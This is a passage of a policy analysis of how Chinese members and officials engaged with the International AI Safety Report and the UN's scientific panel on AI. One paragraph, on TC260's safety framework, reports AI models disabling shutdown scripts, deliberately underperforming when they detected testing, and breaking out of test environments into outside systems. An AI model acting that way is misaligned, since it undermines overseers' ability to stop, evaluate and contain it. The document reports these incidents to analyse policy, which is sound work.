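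To avoid conflicts of interest, Bengio excluded private-sector representatives from giving input to the interim report. But Kitano, a Sony employee nominated by Japan, still reviewed the draft.

Oweke counts four members of the UN panel who work at big American technology companies, and they face a similar problem. Their employers have a direct interest in what the panel writes about market concentration and regulation. Outsiders cannot judge how serious these conflicts are without published declarations of interest.

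#### The Russian member

According to the United Nations record of the meeting at which the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine complained that Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, including the bank, were a potential conflict of interest. The preliminary report gives this complaint some support.

It lists Sberbank's GigaChat among the world's notable open-weight models and cites a post on the company's own blog. It also describes an unnamed health assistant that reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". The reference shows that the assistant runs on GigaChat. Its list of useful international conferences includes AI Journey, which Sberbank organises.

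GigaChat is little known outside Russia, and 40 scientists would be unlikely to pick so many examples connected with one Russian bank if none of them worked there. None of this proves that Neznamov wrote or suggested these passages.

Wang has a possible conflict of the same kind. He founded Alibaba's cloud business, and the preliminary report praises Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. But developers around the world use Qwen, which makes it a much more obvious example than GigaChat, and a panel with no connection to Alibaba would probably have named it too.

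### What Zeng has said about AI risk

Zeng's public record is the best evidence that at least one Chinese member says things his government does not. In March 2023, he signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. That May, he and Ya-Qin Zhang signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

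Two months later, Zeng spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. He warned that AI could lead to human extinction in both the near and long term. He said that today's systems only process information without really understanding it, so people should not trust them to make decisions. He also wanted humans to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons, 16 months before Xi and Biden agreed on that principle.

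China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke at the same meeting. He too wanted AI to stay under control, and compared the danger to a runaway horse. But he also accused an unnamed developed country of obstructing other countries' technological progress. Unlike Zeng, he did not call for a pause or talk about extinction.

The two men agreed that the UN should have a central role. Zeng suggested that the Security Council consider a working group on AI. His views on institutions were therefore close to his government's, but he was much more alarmed about the technology.

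He went further in March 2024, when he signed the Beijing statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which proposed red lines for AI development. The Chinese government had called for human control of AI but had not adopted those red lines.

Beijing kept Zeng as its nominee after all this. Officials presumably knew his views on extinction when they nominated him, since he had expressed them at the Security Council a few months earlier. They evidently did not require a nominee to repeat official language word for word.

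This is good evidence that Zeng thinks for himself about extreme risks, but much weaker evidence that he would contradict the government on a subject it considers sensitive. None of these statements criticises Chinese censorship, surveillance or military research. A scientist in Beijing can warn about superintelligence without embarrassing any particular official, but a warning about police use of facial recognition would embarrass the officials responsible.

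We also can't tell from Zeng's statements what he wrote in his comments on the Report. He may have argued for stronger warnings about loss of control, or left that to the many other contributors who shared his concern.

### The only recorded dissent came from Ireland

The interim report's "Differing views" appendix is the clearest public record of disagreement among the government nominees. It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, and nothing from Zeng.

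Seoighe's first objection was that the tone was "excessively negative". He worried that readers would think the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report.

His second note asked future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, along with the regulations that might reduce the harm. He also considered it a significant omission that the report didn't explain how human rights assessments could help before developers build and release a system, and he wanted future editions to do so.

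Zeng had the same right as Seoighe to have his views noted, so he either had no serious objection left or chose not to have one printed.

Zeng's silence is not suspicious, because none of the other 30 nominees, including Khan, the US Commerce Department official, recorded a dissent either. Some may have got what they wanted during the earlier review, and others may have thought a public objection would look petty. Zeng could also have feared trouble at home, but there is no more evidence for that than for the other explanations.

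Ireland's case shows what evidence of influence would look like. Seoighe made a specific written complaint and later said publicly that the team had dealt with Ireland's concern about human rights. Nobody has published similar evidence for a Chinese contributor.

### How the Report's treatment of China changed

#### Chinese models

Chinese models have become much more prominent in the Report. For its first examples of general-purpose AI, the interim report cites six families of language models, one of which, Qwen, is Chinese. The February 2026 report lists 12 language systems as examples in its opening chapter, including five from Chinese developers: Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and Zhipu's GLM-4.5.

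These counts cover only the introductory examples of language systems, not every mention of a Chinese model. The two lists differ in length and purpose, so the comparison is rough. But the rise from one in six to five in twelve is consistent with Chinese companies having released many more strong models.

Chinese membership hardly changed, so it cannot explain the rise. Zhipu did not review the 2026 edition, but its model is still on the list.

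The reports' treatment of DeepSeek changed in the same way. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio discussed DeepSeek's R1 model in a late note. By 2026, DeepSeek was a standard example in the background chapter, which uses it to explain distillation, a method of training one model on the outputs of another.

That passage contains two mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as one of R1's "smaller student models", but the two are the same size. They also write that DeepSeek did not report V3's pre-training cost, but the company's technical report, published in December 2024, put it at about $5.3 million.

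The mistakes are small, but they are about the best-known Chinese model. Yao, Zhang and China's nominee all had the chance to comment on the draft. They may have missed the passage or concentrated on other chapters, or someone may have pointed out the problem and the writers didn't fix it. Either way, Chinese participation did not guarantee a careful check of the Report's claims about Chinese AI.

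#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models matter to China because its companies release so many of them. The January 2025 edition of the Report discussed these models at the end of its chapter on risks, and the 2026 edition moved the discussion to the chapter on managing risks.

The argument is still balanced, though it might look friendlier to open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues write that these models help researchers and businesses, especially those with few resources. They also warn that developers cannot recall a model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to trace.

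The warnings became more urgent as the models improved. The November 2025 update, which Bengio and the independent writers wrote and the UK government published, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A Chinese developer could welcome this as recognition of its progress, and a regulator could see it as a reason for stricter rules.

#### Chinese regulation and safety research

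The executive summary, the most widely read part of the 2026 edition, covers Chinese rules and safety research much less than Chinese models. It mentions that a small number of governments are turning voluntary safety practices into law but does not name them, and it does not single out any Chinese safety research.

The summary treats other countries' laws and research the same way, so this is not a sign of bias. But the Chinese contributors did not get China's experience of regulating AI featured prominently. That experience would have been a natural subject for Ng, who publishes research on AI safety in China.

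#### The global AI divide

The Report moved away from one of China's main interests, the gap between countries that can develop AI and those that can't. The interim report had a section on the "Global AI Divide", and Bengio wrote that he wanted the next edition to cover it in more detail. The January 2025 edition had a section on the gap in AI research and development. The 2026 edition has no such section, although it still mentions unequal adoption of AI.

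If China was trying to make development a main theme of the Report, it failed. But it may have been content to leave development to the UN panel, since it wanted the UN to lead.

### What the UN panel published

The preliminary report of 1 July 2026 is a better place to look for Chinese priorities, because China had told the panel what it wanted. The table compares the requests China made in February and June with the published text.

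| What China wanted | What the panel published | Who else wanted something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building as a "core issue" | A section on capacity, one of eight on the main evidence | The Group of 77, Uganda and, in a narrower form, Britain |
| Attention to countries at different stages of development | Repeated warnings that most evidence comes from rich countries | The Group of 77 and Iran |
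| More sharing of open-source technology | Praise for its use in developing countries, with warnings about misuse | India, in its foreword to the 2026 Report |
| No AI "iron curtain" | No mention of export controls | The Group of 77, which asked about technology transfer |
| "Practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations | Possible measures, but no formal recommendations | The Group of 77 |

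#### Capacity-building

The panel argues that besides access to AI tools, countries need computing infrastructure, skilled people and governments that understand the technology. Otherwise they may be able to use foreign models but have little control over the models' standards, safeguards or suitability for local conditions.

The panel backs this with figures from the UN's trade and development agency: 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

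Possible remedies include local data centres, joint doctoral programmes, open-weight models and national AI safety institutes. The panel also suggests that countries may need to pool their money, data and computing power, and mentions Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI.

Both China and Britain could be pleased with this section. Britain wanted the panel to emphasise expertise and testing methods, not just infrastructure. The panel also writes that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff they need, which presents capacity as a problem for almost every country rather than an obligation of rich countries to poor ones.

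#### Concentration of computing power

The panel's figures on concentration are less convenient for China. They show that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The two countries produced about 88% of the total and hold most of the computing power.

China presents itself as a partner of developing countries against technological monopoly, but the panel's figures show that it and the United States dominate AI. Fudan University's summary of the section containing these figures gives those for the United States but leaves out China's.

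The same section describes how a single company can control an important step in the supply chain. Its examples are ASML in Europe, which makes chipmaking machines; TSMC in East Asia, which makes advanced chips; and Nvidia in the United States, which designs them.

The panel's use of "East Asia" is not good evidence that Wang or Song intervened, even though TSMC is Taiwanese and Beijing would certainly prefer this term to any wording that treated Taiwan as a country. UN documents do not treat Taiwan as a separate country, and UN staff helped edit the text. The panel also wrote "Europe" instead of naming the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

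#### Qwen and DeepSeek

The panel names Qwen and DeepSeek in a one-page box on open-source AI and credits Chinese developers with giving the field "a powerful impetus". The box's short history also includes the BLOOM project, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, France's Mistral and models from the United Arab Emirates and Russia.

Leaving out the Chinese models would have been strange, because the panel was describing how open models had spread beyond a few American companies, and DeepSeek's R1 was one of the most widely discussed releases of 2025.

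In the box, the panel also warns that developers cannot take back a dangerous model once they have released it. Elsewhere, it compares different kinds of release and rates an open-weight developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none". For closed models, the rating is "maximum but currently insufficient". Neither passage favours the Chinese approach of releasing open-weight models.

The words "China" and "Chinese" appear only six times in the text from the executive summary to the end of the section on next steps, including footnotes but excluding the list of members and the references. Five of these mentions are about China's share of computing power, models or users, and the sixth is in the sentence about Qwen and DeepSeek.

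A chart of AI companies' revenue also lists Z.ai, the name Zhipu now uses internationally, as a source of data, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral.

#### Export controls

The report never mentions export controls. This is its most striking difference from China's position, since Chinese diplomats regularly complain about American restrictions and in June warned the panel about an "iron curtain".

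The panel comes closest in a passage on dependence. It writes that national security concerns will probably limit access to the most powerful models, and that better access to computing power around the world would reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". That phrase could apply equally to American chip policy or to a cloud company that cuts off a customer.

The omission has several possible explanations. The members had only three months, and an argument about sanctions could have split a panel that wanted to look scientific. The American members might have objected to criticism of US policy. China also restricts exports of rare earths, so a full discussion might also have been uncomfortable for Beijing.

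Fudan University's commentary lists export controls affecting chip and mineral supply chains among the subjects that need more study. If Wang or Song agreed and said so during drafting, the text does not reflect it.

#### Passages that Beijing might dislike

The panel also covers subjects that are sensitive in China. It warns that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations, and that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could lead to "authoritarian capture". It cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable answers about countries with tighter control of the media.

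The preliminary report claims only broad agreement among the panel's members, so Wang and Song may not have endorsed every one of these passages, but it contains no objection from either of them. If the Chinese government was using them to keep unwelcome subjects out of the report, it did not fully succeed.

The Chinese members could still have softened the wording. The panel does not name China when it discusses surveillance or media control. It also cites Anthropic's November 2025 report on a cyber-espionage campaign without mentioning that the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group.

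But the panel is also discreet about other countries. It describes robocalls that imitated "a sitting Head of State" without naming President Biden, and it discusses an annulled presidential election but names Romania only in a footnote. A general reluctance to embarrass UN member states explains the wording at least as well as Chinese pressure does.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The text would probably have looked much the same without Wang and Song, so the matches in the table of Chinese requests are not necessarily successes for China.

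Other members had at least as much reason as the Chinese members to write about capacity. Seventeen of the 40 members are from Group of 77 countries other than China. They include researchers from Uganda, Ethiopia and Burkina Faso, who already know that computing power is scarce and that AI works badly in many African languages.

Some of the requests also came too late to shape much of the report. China asked for more open-source sharing and warned about an iron curtain on 19 June, 12 days before the report came out, when the panel had already done most of its writing. China asked for capacity-building in February, early enough to influence the report, but governments had already made it a major theme of the negotiations that created the panel.

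The discussion of open-weight models also reflects the market, because Qwen and DeepSeek were important enough by 2026 that any competent survey would have included them. To show that a Chinese member made a difference, we would need to find something in the reports that other experts would probably have missed.

One possible sign is whose research the panel cites. The reference list names at least nine of the 40 members as authors, including Bengio, Schölkopf, Lu and Anna Korhonen of Finland. It does not name Wang or Song. This count will miss some people because the list shortens long author lists.

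Self-citation is also a better test for academics than for engineers and executives. Wang could have explained how cloud companies allocate scarce chips, or Song could have corrected a claim about robots, without citing his own work.

The panel cites Zeng's 2025 index of AI governance in different countries to support its criticism that some policies have no tools for measuring their effects. Zeng is not a member, so Chinese research can influence the panel without coming from one of its members.

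Members might also have influenced the reports by keeping things out. A Chinese member could have persuaded colleagues to drop a sentence about Chinese surveillance, or an American member could have done the same with a sentence about export controls. Readers couldn't tell from the finished report that anyone had proposed the sentence.

### What drafts and comments would show

The most useful evidence would be successive drafts, each reviewer's comments and the writers' replies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes these for its reports, so outsiders can see which government or scientist asked for a change and whether the writers agreed.

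Neither AI assessment seems to have done this. The United Nations links to earlier versions of the resolution that created its panel, so outsiders can follow the argument over nominations, but no drafts of the preliminary report appear to be public.

Zeng's comments on the Report would show whether he sent technical corrections or government positions. If he asked for stronger warnings about loss of control and the next draft included them, that would be good evidence that he influenced the Report. If his comments closely matched a foreign ministry statement, it would be reasonable to ask whether he wrote them himself.

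For the UN panel, dated drafts of a few passages would answer much of the question. They might show, for example, that an early draft named Chinese surveillance and a later one did not, or that the section on Qwen appeared only after Wang joined the discussion. It would also help to know which working groups he and Song belonged to and what each drafted.

Even complete records could miss suggestions made in conversation, and they would not show whether a member stayed silent because he knew what his employer would think. The three UN University staff who helped with the drafting and the nine rapporteurs from UN bodies could also have changed the wording for reasons unrelated to any government.

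Publishing all this could make members more cautious, which is a fair reason to keep some discussions private. To reduce this problem, the panel could release comments after the report comes out and remove names where a member faces a real risk. This would make Chinese influence harder to trace, but readers could still see which arguments changed the text.

In February, Britain asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Journalists could also ask Wang and Song what they did. The United Nations offered interviews with panel members when it launched the report, and expected more than 30 of them to attend the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week.

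## How far the Chinese government trusts and uses the two assessments

The Chinese government has publicly supported the UN panel, but there is little evidence that it uses the findings of either assessment. It agreed in 2023 to support the Report and has kept its seat on the Expert Advisory Panel, but officials don't seem to have praised any edition. When they explain how China deals with AI risks, they point to Chinese policies.

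Beijing probably supports the UN panel more because it is part of the UN than because Wang and Song are on it. The Report has also had Chinese contributors since 2024, including a Turing Award winner and a scientist Beijing nominated, but Beijing has not given it the same support.

### Four steps from attention to reliance

Outsiders can't see how much Chinese officials trust a document, but they can see some of what officials do with it. Four kinds of behaviour are evidence of credibility, and each shows more than the one before:

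1. **Attention:** State media cover the assessment, or someone translates it into Chinese.
2. **Endorsement:** Officials praise it or support it in public.
3. **Use:** Laws, policy papers or technical standards cite it or adopt its ideas.
4. **Reliance:** The government decides something because of what the assessment found.

Attention and endorsement take little effort. A government can praise a UN body for diplomatic reasons even if no government official has read the body's findings. Use and reliance would show that the science itself helped a policymaker. Officials can also skip one of these steps, for instance by borrowing an idea from a report they have never mentioned in public.

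| Step | The Report | The UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A Chinese summary, published by Britain; an English article in China Daily | Same-day coverage by Xinhua; a long, favourable review from Fudan University |
| Endorsement | China keeps its seat; no official praise known | China's vote in February, its statement in June and the Shanghai chair's statement in July |
| Use | Unnamed experts see its risk categories in Chinese law | A Tsinghua academic cites it in state media; no official use known |
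| Reliance | None known | None known |

### The Report: a British translation and an article from Washington

The UK government published the Chinese version of the January 2025 edition's summary under Crown copyright. It covers only the key findings and executive summary.

The translation is careless in places. It gives Zeng's and Ng's names in Chinese characters but leaves Yao's and Ya-Qin Zhang's in English, so an official skimming the list could miss one of China's most famous computer scientists. Responsible AI UK appears as "Responsible 人工智能UK", with only the "AI" translated. One sentence should warn readers that much AI research is not yet settled science, but it describes the research as not yet "scientific content".

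These slips suggest that none of the Chinese contributors checked the text closely, perhaps because the secretariat never asked them to. The translation shows that Britain wanted Chinese readers, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone in Beijing wanted to read the Report.

Members of the advisory panel are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, so promoting them in China was partly Zeng's job. His published profiles don't mention him doing so. The assessment of frontier AI that he led for the World Internet Conference may be easier to bring to Chinese officials than a document from a British secretariat.

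Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, reported for the state-run China Daily on a seminar about the Report's February 2026 edition at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Two of the Report's writers, Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper, spoke there. Xu mentioned that China was among the countries that nominated or supported the experts, but didn't name any of the four Chinese contributors.

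Xu picked out several points that reflect well on China. Chinese developers produced 24.2% of notable AI models in 2024, and their open-weight models had in some cases cut the gap with the best closed models to less than a year. The article also has a section on how the Report treats China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (official guidelines from 2025) and voluntary safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

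China Daily is a state newspaper that publishes in English, mainly for foreigners. It was using the Report to show these readers that international experts take Chinese AI policy seriously, not to tell Chinese officials to heed the Report. Still, the article is not propaganda, since Xu also quoted the warning that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

### Do the Report's ideas appear in Chinese policy?

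The best evidence that the Chinese government uses the Report comes from a private meeting of AI policy experts on 23 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that participants saw the Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) in Chinese AI law, where the categories were "driving downstream tracking work". If this is right, the Report has influenced Chinese policy more than any public statement from Beijing suggests.

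The claim is hard to check, because the speakers were anonymous and the published summary doesn't identify the law. One way to test it is to look at the latest edition of China's safety guidelines, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework isn't a law, but it shows how Chinese regulators organise the subject.

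TC260 also uses three categories, though not the same three:

| | The Report, January 2025 | TC260, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First category | Malicious use, such as scams and cyberattacks | Risks inherent in models, algorithms, data and computing |
| Second category | Malfunctions, such as bias and unreliable answers | Risks from applying AI, including its use in cyberattacks |
| Third category | Systemic risks, such as job losses and dependence on a few companies | Secondary effects on society, the environment and ethics |
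| Where loss of human control belongs | Malfunctions | Secondary effects |

The two lists share many risks, as any two lists of AI risks would. But they group them differently, and TC260 adds a risk that reflects China's own situation, warning that certain countries are using export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. The framework therefore doesn't look like a copy of the Report, though the experts may have had another document in mind.

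#### Whose evidence TC260 used

The framework includes a box on AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. According to TC260, some models did not stop when users told them to and disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

Both assessments cover this kind of behaviour, but TC260 credits only "relevant industry reports", without naming any. The break-in may be the breach of the AI company Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model. The experts were discussing that breach as recent news in July. If so, the Chinese drafters were following events faster than a yearly assessment allows.

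The framework draws much more obviously on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Its preface opens with a sentence word for word from the speech, which People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed in full. TC260 also promises to look for answers to the four questions Xi asked there, such as how people should get along with machines that think.

Drafters of a Chinese policy document gain authority by quoting Xi and gain little by quoting a report from a British secretariat. They could have read the whole Report and still not cited it, so a missing citation is weak evidence that they ignored it.

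A citation in a law or a compulsory technical standard would therefore be strong evidence of use. A citation in the risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote together would be weaker evidence, because Concordia AI employs Ng and neither organisation makes rules. Citations in papers from the China AI Safety and Development Association would also be weaker evidence, because its members are research institutions, not regulators.

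California's law SB 53 requires AI companies to report certain safety incidents. Tanner and colleagues write that these reporting rules draw on the Report and on a study the state commissioned. No similar link between the Report and a Chinese law seems to be public.

### The UN panel: praise for the parts about development

Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the panel's preliminary report on the day it came out. Its article, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), follows the UN's press release closely and includes Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The article has no comment from a Chinese official and doesn't mention Wang or Song, although their selection had made the news in China that February.

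The warmest Chinese response came from Fudan University, whose review praised the panel for replacing "a competition of opinions" with evidence-based consensus. The review called the report "positive, robust" and a common starting point for discussion. It also argued that Wang and Song's participation made the assessment more complete from the global South's point of view.

The review comes from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which officially debuted at the opening ceremony of the 2025 World AI Conference (Chen 2026, *AI for good, co-creating the future*). A centre introduced at that event is unlikely to praise something the government dislikes, so its approval is a reasonable sign that officials were comfortable with the report, though it doesn't show that they planned to act on it.

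Fudan's reviewers also pointed out that the listed donors were three rich countries and a private foundation. They argued that the global North has a greater responsibility to pay because it holds most of the computing power, data and money, and that funding should bring "shared ownership" as well as the donors' agendas. This argument suits China, which has the world's second-largest share of AI computing power but presents itself as part of the South.

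Xiao Qian, a vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute of AI International Governance, came closer to using the findings. *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), an article for the state broadcaster CGTN, cited the panel's argument that the AI divide is increasingly about who can shape the technology, not just who has access to it.

Xiao then criticized export controls on advanced chips, a complaint the article doesn't attribute to the panel, and presented China's own initiatives as the answer to both problems. A reader could easily think that the UN's scientists had endorsed the whole argument. Using an expert report this way is normal, and Western commentators do it too, but Xiao was using the panel to support a position China already held.

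Most of these responses focus on development, but some experts at the July meeting thought the panel's main achievement was taking the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security.

### Geneva and Shanghai, July 2026

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, which opened on 6 July 2026. Guterres told the delegates that countries now had "a shared base of evidence", according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript. He then listed three warnings from the panel, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of a shared sense of truth.

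China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke the same day on "Bridging AI Divides". The panel had just published a section on that subject, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of his speech, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), doesn't mention the panel. The summary is only a few paragraphs long, so Jia may have referred to the panel in the speech itself. According to the summary, he supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, asked for a focus on capacity-building, and said that countries should be able to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides".

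#### Xi's speech

Xi gave the opening speech at the Shanghai conference 11 days later, with Guterres in the audience. He called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, and for countries to recognise "the important role of the United Nations", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He didn't mention the panel or the Report.

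Leaders rarely discuss expert committees in keynote speeches, so the omission doesn't mean much by itself. The money is more informative. In June, Bengio had asked the General Assembly to keep funding the panel's meetings in person, which he considered vital to its work. China was not among the donors listed in July. In Shanghai, Xi promised a range of Chinese programmes for developing countries over the next five years:

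- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars
- AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- A Chinese weather-warning system, MAZU, for 30 countries

The panel presumably costs very little compared with these programmes, and China could have afforded both. A small donation would have been an easy way to show support, but it might have led American critics to accuse Beijing of buying influence, which would be a good reason not to give money directly.

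#### The chair's statement

China's clearest written endorsement of the panel is in the statement it issued as chair of the Shanghai conference. In the 11th of 15 points, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), China supports the Global Dialogue and the panel "in playing their due roles". A chair's statement doesn't need other governments' agreement, so this is good evidence of what China itself was willing to endorse publicly.

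The statement supports the panel as an institution. Four earlier points deal with AI risks, including attacks on power grids and banks, AI agents that need clear limits, and misuse by terrorists. The panel had covered several of these subjects two weeks before, but the statement doesn't refer to its evidence.

The Chinese text also leaves "independent" out of the panel's name, while the English text includes it. This is probably just a shortening, since China's representative had explicitly supported the panel's independence in June. Still, Chinese readers of the statement would not learn that the panel is independent, which is what its Western supporters value most about it.

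#### A direct question in September

On 15 September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development and how China assesses the risks. Both assessments are meant to answer a similar question.

Guo replied that China takes the risks seriously and wants safeguards against losing control of AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). As evidence, Guo cited the safety framework that TC260 had released the day before. Guo also repeated China's support for the UN's role but, in Xinhua's account, mentioned neither assessment. A spokesperson would naturally promote a new Chinese policy, but the answer also suggests that the ministry did not think first of the panel's report when preparing for questions about risk.

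### Is WAICO an alternative to the panel?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could be a sign that China doesn't trust the UN to do this work. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. The organisation is outside the UN system, and its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

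Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance", while Chinese officials describe WAICO as a complement to the UN. Which description fits better depends on which part of the UN's work one compares WAICO with.

#### Compared with the panel's science

According to the chair's statement, WAICO is meant to help countries in the global South speed up AI development and get better at creating, using and governing the technology. Its published aims don't include reviewing research or producing an annual scientific report, and they give governments no reason to ignore the UN's report. So far, then, WAICO is not a rival to the panel.

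China also took care to connect WAICO with the UN. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that the founding agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and that Guterres attended the signing. In a speech the next day, he thanked China for bringing people together, according to the UN press release *Secretary-General* (2026). He would probably have been less friendly if he had thought China was trying to replace the UN's scientific panel.

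Chinese institutions have worked on AI testing through the UN as well. In July, at a Geneva summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative on evaluating AI models. The academy asked organisations around the world to share their testing methods and resources.

#### Compared with the UN's capacity-building

WAICO competes much more directly with the UN's plans for capacity-building. In Geneva, Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a new UN-supported capacity-building network. He also planned to propose a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power, and asked governments to "back the funds". Money and staff that China puts into WAICO are not available for the network or the fund.

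Beijing has kept recruiting members for WAICO. On 26 October, Guo invited more countries to join and to explore new ways of cooperating on capacity-building, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

Chinese domestic policy has started to refer to WAICO as well. In the opening principles of its safety framework, TC260 calls for full use of "authoritative, open platforms" for international cooperation and gives WAICO as its example. The passage doesn't name the UN, even though Chinese diplomats constantly call the UN the main channel. This is the best evidence that China treats WAICO as more than a supplement, though the passage is about aligning rules and standards, not scientific advice.

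Several experts at the July meeting doubted that WAICO would achieve much. They noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and saw it as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy.

#### What would change this assessment

If WAICO set up its own scientific panel, especially one covering the same risks, that would strongly suggest China wanted an alternative. A Chinese donation to the UN panel would be evidence against this.

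The General Assembly's 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact will also offer evidence of China's commitment. Tanner and colleagues report that the Global Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Without the Dialogue, the panel would lose its main audience, and WAICO would become a more attractive place for governments to discuss AI. China would show more commitment by arguing to keep both UN bodies than it did by voting for a list of members or including a line in a chair's statement.

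### Where the panel's credibility comes from

The assessments could have gained credibility in Beijing from Chinese membership, the UN's sponsorship, Bengio's reputation, and Chinese scientists' own concern about AI risks. Nobody has surveyed Chinese officials about this, but the two assessments are similar enough for a rough comparison.

China has explicitly supported only the UN panel, although Bengio leads or co-leads both assessments and Chinese scientists make up about 4% to 5% of each. Chinese membership does not seem to be the main reason for official support. The Report's Chinese contributors include Yao, who is better known as a scientist than either Wang or Song on the panel, and Zeng, whom the Chinese government chose itself.

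The UN's sponsorship is the most likely explanation. China already wanted the UN to lead on AI before the panel existed, and supporting the panel fits that policy whoever its members are. It may also matter that the panel covers development, which the Report no longer does. A comparison of only two bodies can't separate these explanations.

Chinese membership has probably helped in a smaller way. Fudan's reviewers used it to present the report as partly a Chinese achievement, and Chinese officials would have found it harder to support a UN panel with two Americans and nobody from China. Membership may therefore have been necessary for China's support but not the reason for it. That would also explain why state media reported the two men's selection but ignored them when the report came out.

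Bengio's reputation seems to attract more attention than endorsement in China. Xinhua and China Daily both quoted him, and Chinese scientists such as Yao and Zhang have worked with him for years, but his role as chair of the Report has not led Chinese officials to praise it.

The last explanation is the hardest to test. Zeng, Yao and Zhang were warning about extreme risks before either assessment had published anything. Zeng also sits on two national committees, where he could pass on what he learned from the Report, and officials might adopt an idea from it without knowing its source. TC260's framework is consistent with this, because it calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks and warns that AI systems are starting to improve themselves. But officials could equally have taken these ideas from company reports or the news.

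The experts at the July meeting disagreed about what would make Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risks seriously. Some thought policymakers would wait for evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Others thought recent American policy and new models had already begun to change policymakers' minds. In the published summary, neither group names a scientific assessment as a cause.
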